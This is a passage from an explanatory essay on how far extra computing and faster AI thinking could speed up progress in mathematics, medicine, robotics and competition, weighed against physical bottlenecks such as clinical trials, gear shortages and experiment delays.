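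That is still very little computing. At $2 an hour per H100, $220,000 would rent the world's whole stock of AI chips for about 20 seconds. An AI with a small share of the stock could use a thousand times as much computing as Adamczewski and Bloom did, without any new hardware. Whether this would work depends on how much the attempts differ. At first glance, six disproofs of one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, while two disproofs of another were essentially the same.

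Most of the 68 problems may not need that much persistence. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counted 17 solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A better model, more computing or both could explain the jump. Either way, the jump shows that 172 failures by one model were weak evidence that the problems were out of reach.

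The budget also had to cover translation into Lean, which can take more work than finding the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof about distances between points that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines were for a known result that nobody had yet translated.

An AI that can choose its problems gets more from the same computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten new results from an internal version of Astra and estimates that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. That figure probably leaves out failed attempts, since the blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI had the model try many open problems and it solved these ten. He thinks the main obstacle is often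 just asking the right question. But if the goal is to prove one particular theorem, solving other problems doesn't achieve it.

### When each added element doubles the cost

For some problems, even enormous amounts of extra computing make little difference. Take an AI that has to pick the best combination of measures against a disease, where the measures interact so strongly that it has to check every combination. With $n$ measures there are $2^n$ combinations, so each added measure doubles the work. If the AI gets $k$ times the computing, the number of measures it can handle grows by

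$$\Delta n = \log_2 k$$

For $k$ = 1,000 this is 9.97. An AI that can handle 40 measures today could handle 50 with a thousand times the computing, and price-performance would take about 17 years to improve that much. If hardware progress stopped for ten years, the AI could handle about six fewer measures than it otherwise would, so the pace of hardware progress makes little difference to such a problem.

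The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of scaling to argue against a sudden rise of superhuman AI. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet modelling molecules is still hard. If each added particle doubles the work, a trillionfold increase in computing makes room for only about 40 more particles. Naam also considered what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$ times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

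In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern finds this last step absurd because the AI could "design" a mind with 100 percent of its intelligence by copying itself. He also points out that Naam's growth curves level off because Naam holds the amount of computing fixed. An AI that can get more machines can keep going by using more computing for each step.

His main reply is that results about computational complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and few real goals require those. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible, even though in theory the problem becomes hopeless as the number of cities grows.

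An AI can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow white lines on the floor. Encryption is a harder case, because a key that is almost right is useless. But Gwern notes that American intelligence agencies got around strong encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem. They tapped cables, stole keys and tampered with computers during shipping.

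Finally, a small advantage may be enough. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. Chess is far too complex for either to play perfectly. Based on these ratings, the program would score about 94 percent in single games and, if no games are drawn, would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

Gwern's reply works well against the claim that complexity makes AI weak, but it gives little reason to want faster hardware. Approximations, white lines and stolen keys are better methods, and an AI can find them using the hardware it already has. He also grants that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

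### Drugs and trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five things that would hold back an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He takes plentiful computing for granted by assuming that the AI runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Faster thinking doesn't make cells grow or animals age any faster, and many experiments have to be done one after another. Data may also be missing, as in particle physics, which has many good theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws set limits that no one can change, such as the speed of light.

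A drug programme illustrates the first and fourth of these. Amodei gives no breakdown of its time, so the figures in the table are assumptions. The programme takes ten years, with three spent on thinking (analysis, design and planning), four on recruiting and treating enough patients, and three on watching what happens to them.

| Change | Thinking | Recruiting and treating | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
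| None | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 11 days | 4 years | 3 years | 7.0 years |
| Thinking 100,000 times as fast | 16 minutes | 4 years | 3 years | 7.0 years |
| Thinking 100 times as fast, drug twice as effective | 11 days | 1 year | 3 years | 4.0 years |
| Thinking 100 times as fast, trials and approval in 9 months | 11 days | 9 months in all | | 0.8 years |

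By Amdahl's law, faster thinking can make this programme at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Thinking a hundred times faster saves almost three years, and any further gains from better hardware could save at most 11 more days.

A more effective drug takes much less time to test. Random differences between patients average out as a trial gets larger, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. A trial can therefore detect an effect twice as large with a quarter of the patients, which cuts four years of recruiting to one. Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

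Failed drugs add even more time. If a team needs three attempts in a row and each spends seven years in trials, the trials alone take 21 years. An AI that could predict from cells or animals which drug will work in people might need only one attempt, which would save 14 years without shortening any trial. It could also run programmes for a hundred diseases at once, as long as there were enough patients and clinics.

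Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a handful of discoveries drive most of the progress, and that people could have made many of them much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. The example gives his argument some support, though hindsight makes any discovery look easier than it was. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

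### Robots and factories

Construction is slow too, but unlike clinical trials, factories can build more of themselves. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI could speed this up. At first, people would still do the physical work, with AI directing them. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. These factors multiply to 12, which the note rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output.

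Robots then take over the physical work too. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. Very small machines that assemble things from tiny parts would come later and could be even faster.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the government statistics on what every American industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly the whole system could produce a copy of itself if machines did all the work. The answer is again about a year, whereas physical output now takes a few decades to double. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about this kind of estimate, claims that output would double yearly even with heavy regulation.

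Real robot makers increase production much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types of robot. It can't grow much faster until new factories open. The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a joint move slowly and exactly. Their supply limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output.

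Present output is thus about 17,000 a year, and reaching the limit takes 4.9 doublings. That is about five years if output doubles yearly and 15 years at the average doubling time of three years. Both figures could be right, because the first applies to a fully automated economy and the second to the present one. But an AI would have to start from the present economy, which has a shortage of gears.

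Chips are unlikely to run out first. If one H100-equivalent can direct one robot, the existing stock could direct 20 million robots, over a thousand times the number of humanoids made each year. Installed computing capacity has also been growing 2.5-fold per year, faster than robots would multiply even in the optimistic estimates. Chips could become the limit if robots multiplied much faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling times of a week, which would mean a thousandfold increase in ten weeks. Chip production would then have to speed up to match, or there would be too few chips to direct the new robots.

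### Staying ahead of rivals

In a contest, an AI gains nothing from better hardware that its rivals get too. Chess ratings show this most clearly. Let each doubling of computing add $a$ points. Since every 400 points multiply the expected odds by ten, a player with computing $C_1$ has the following odds against one with $C_2$:

$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{a/120}$$

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two players' computing. If both get a thousand times as much, the odds stay the same. If only one player's computing doubles, and a doubling is worth 60 points, that player's odds become 1.41 to 1, or a 59 percent chance of winning a game. Over a series of 101 games without draws, this small advantage puts the stronger player ahead about 96 percent of the time. A company that competes with another over many customers, hires and deals is in a similar position.

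The general rate of progress still matters when a rival is months behind. Suppose one AI gets its chips six months before another. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the first has 1.58 times as much as the second at any moment. If it grows by 49 percent a year, the first has only 1.22 times as much. With no growth, the second catches up after six months. Slow hardware progress therefore makes an early start less valuable and favours whoever already owns the most machines.

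Davidson and colleagues apply this to countries. If AI improves quickly through software alone, the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms advances fastest, and most AI computing is in the United States. If progress also requires new factories, they think countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, have a better chance.

Small differences in growth rates add up. A country with a quarter of the world's industrial output would overtake all the others combined in about eight years if its output doubled every 12 months and theirs doubled every 15. With doubling times of 12 and 15 years, this would take about 95 years, leaving the others far more time to respond.

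### Goals made of computation

For an open-ended goal such as running as many happy minds as possible, the result grows in proportion to computing. If one mind takes ten H100-equivalents, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could run two million minds, and every ten more would add another. In the bottleneck test, the elasticity of the result with respect to computing starts at 1 and stays there, whereas a drug programme or a factory reaches a point where more chips add nothing.

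Better software can increase the number of minds that a given amount of hardware can run, but only until each mind uses close to the least computing that its kind needs. After that, increasing the number takes more or better hardware.

Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply that the world's computing could grow by a factor of $10^{20}$, through a millionfold improvement in chips and a $10^{14}$-fold increase in their number from using all of the sun's energy. This would take 50 years if computing grew 2.5-fold per year, and 115 years if it grew 49 percent per year. The AI would have a use for all of this growth, and would then be limited by the sun's energy unless it went to other stars.

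The pace of hardware progress matters less the longer the AI expects to last. If it counts only the minds it can run in the next 50 years, a slowdown from 2.5-fold to 1.49-fold growth a year leaves it with about $10^{8.7}$ times its starting number instead of $10^{20}$. If it expects to keep running for a billion years and reaches full size 65 years later, it loses less than a ten-millionth of the total. Hardware always limits this goal, but an AI that expects to last that long has little reason to worry about slow progress.

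### Can intelligence get around physical delays?

Amodei expects AI to be heavily limited at first by things other than its intelligence, and then to find more and more ways around them, although physical laws will remain. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments could look for a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data could design an instrument to collect it.

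*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the sceptical view.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* accepts that an AI will have many good hypotheses but argues that it must test them in the real world, which takes time. Copies of the AI can run tests side by side and share what they learn, but each copy still has to wait for its own measurements. Simulations can't replace these tests because they contain only what their makers already know. That is why programs trained in simulated games do so well at games, while robots trained in simulation often fail with real objects.

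The post also says that an AI is unlikely to gain much new knowledge by reasoning alone. The solved Erdős problems are evidence against this, but only for mathematics, where nobody has to test an answer on a living thing.

Forethought disagrees in an article on data, arguing that an AI could develop a much better learning method inside a data centre and then apply it to factories and hospitals. A program trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning method has produced programs that mastered each game. If the new method needed as few examples as a person does, the AI could collect them in a few months. Forethought concedes that a shortage of good data would slow AI down at first, partly because people will have written nothing about the techniques that AI invents.

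One reader in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further than Amodei and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he describes. The question is fair, but nobody can list the routes that a smarter mind would find or show that they exist.

An AI may be able to avoid a long delay if the delay comes from the usual method rather than from the goal itself. For example, testing directly whether a drug against ageing adds 30 years to people's lives takes decades. Amodei suggests looking for a reliable biomarker, a measurable sign of how fast someone is ageing, which could show within months whether the drug works. Confirming that the biomarker predicts a long life would also take decades, unless hospitals have kept old blood samples from people whose later lives are on record. An AI that thinks of using those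 samples can avoid the wait. An astronomer who wants to watch a particular star explode, however, has to wait until it does.

Simulation is the most general way to avoid waiting, but it would make hardware the bottleneck again. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells. If simulating one cell in real time took one H100-equivalent, a single virtual patient would need 1.5 million times the world's present stock of computing power. Installed capacity would take about 16 years to grow that much at 2.5-fold per year, and about 36 years at 49 percent per year. A much coarser model might be good enough, as Gwern's examples suggest, but someone would have to compare it with real patients to find out.
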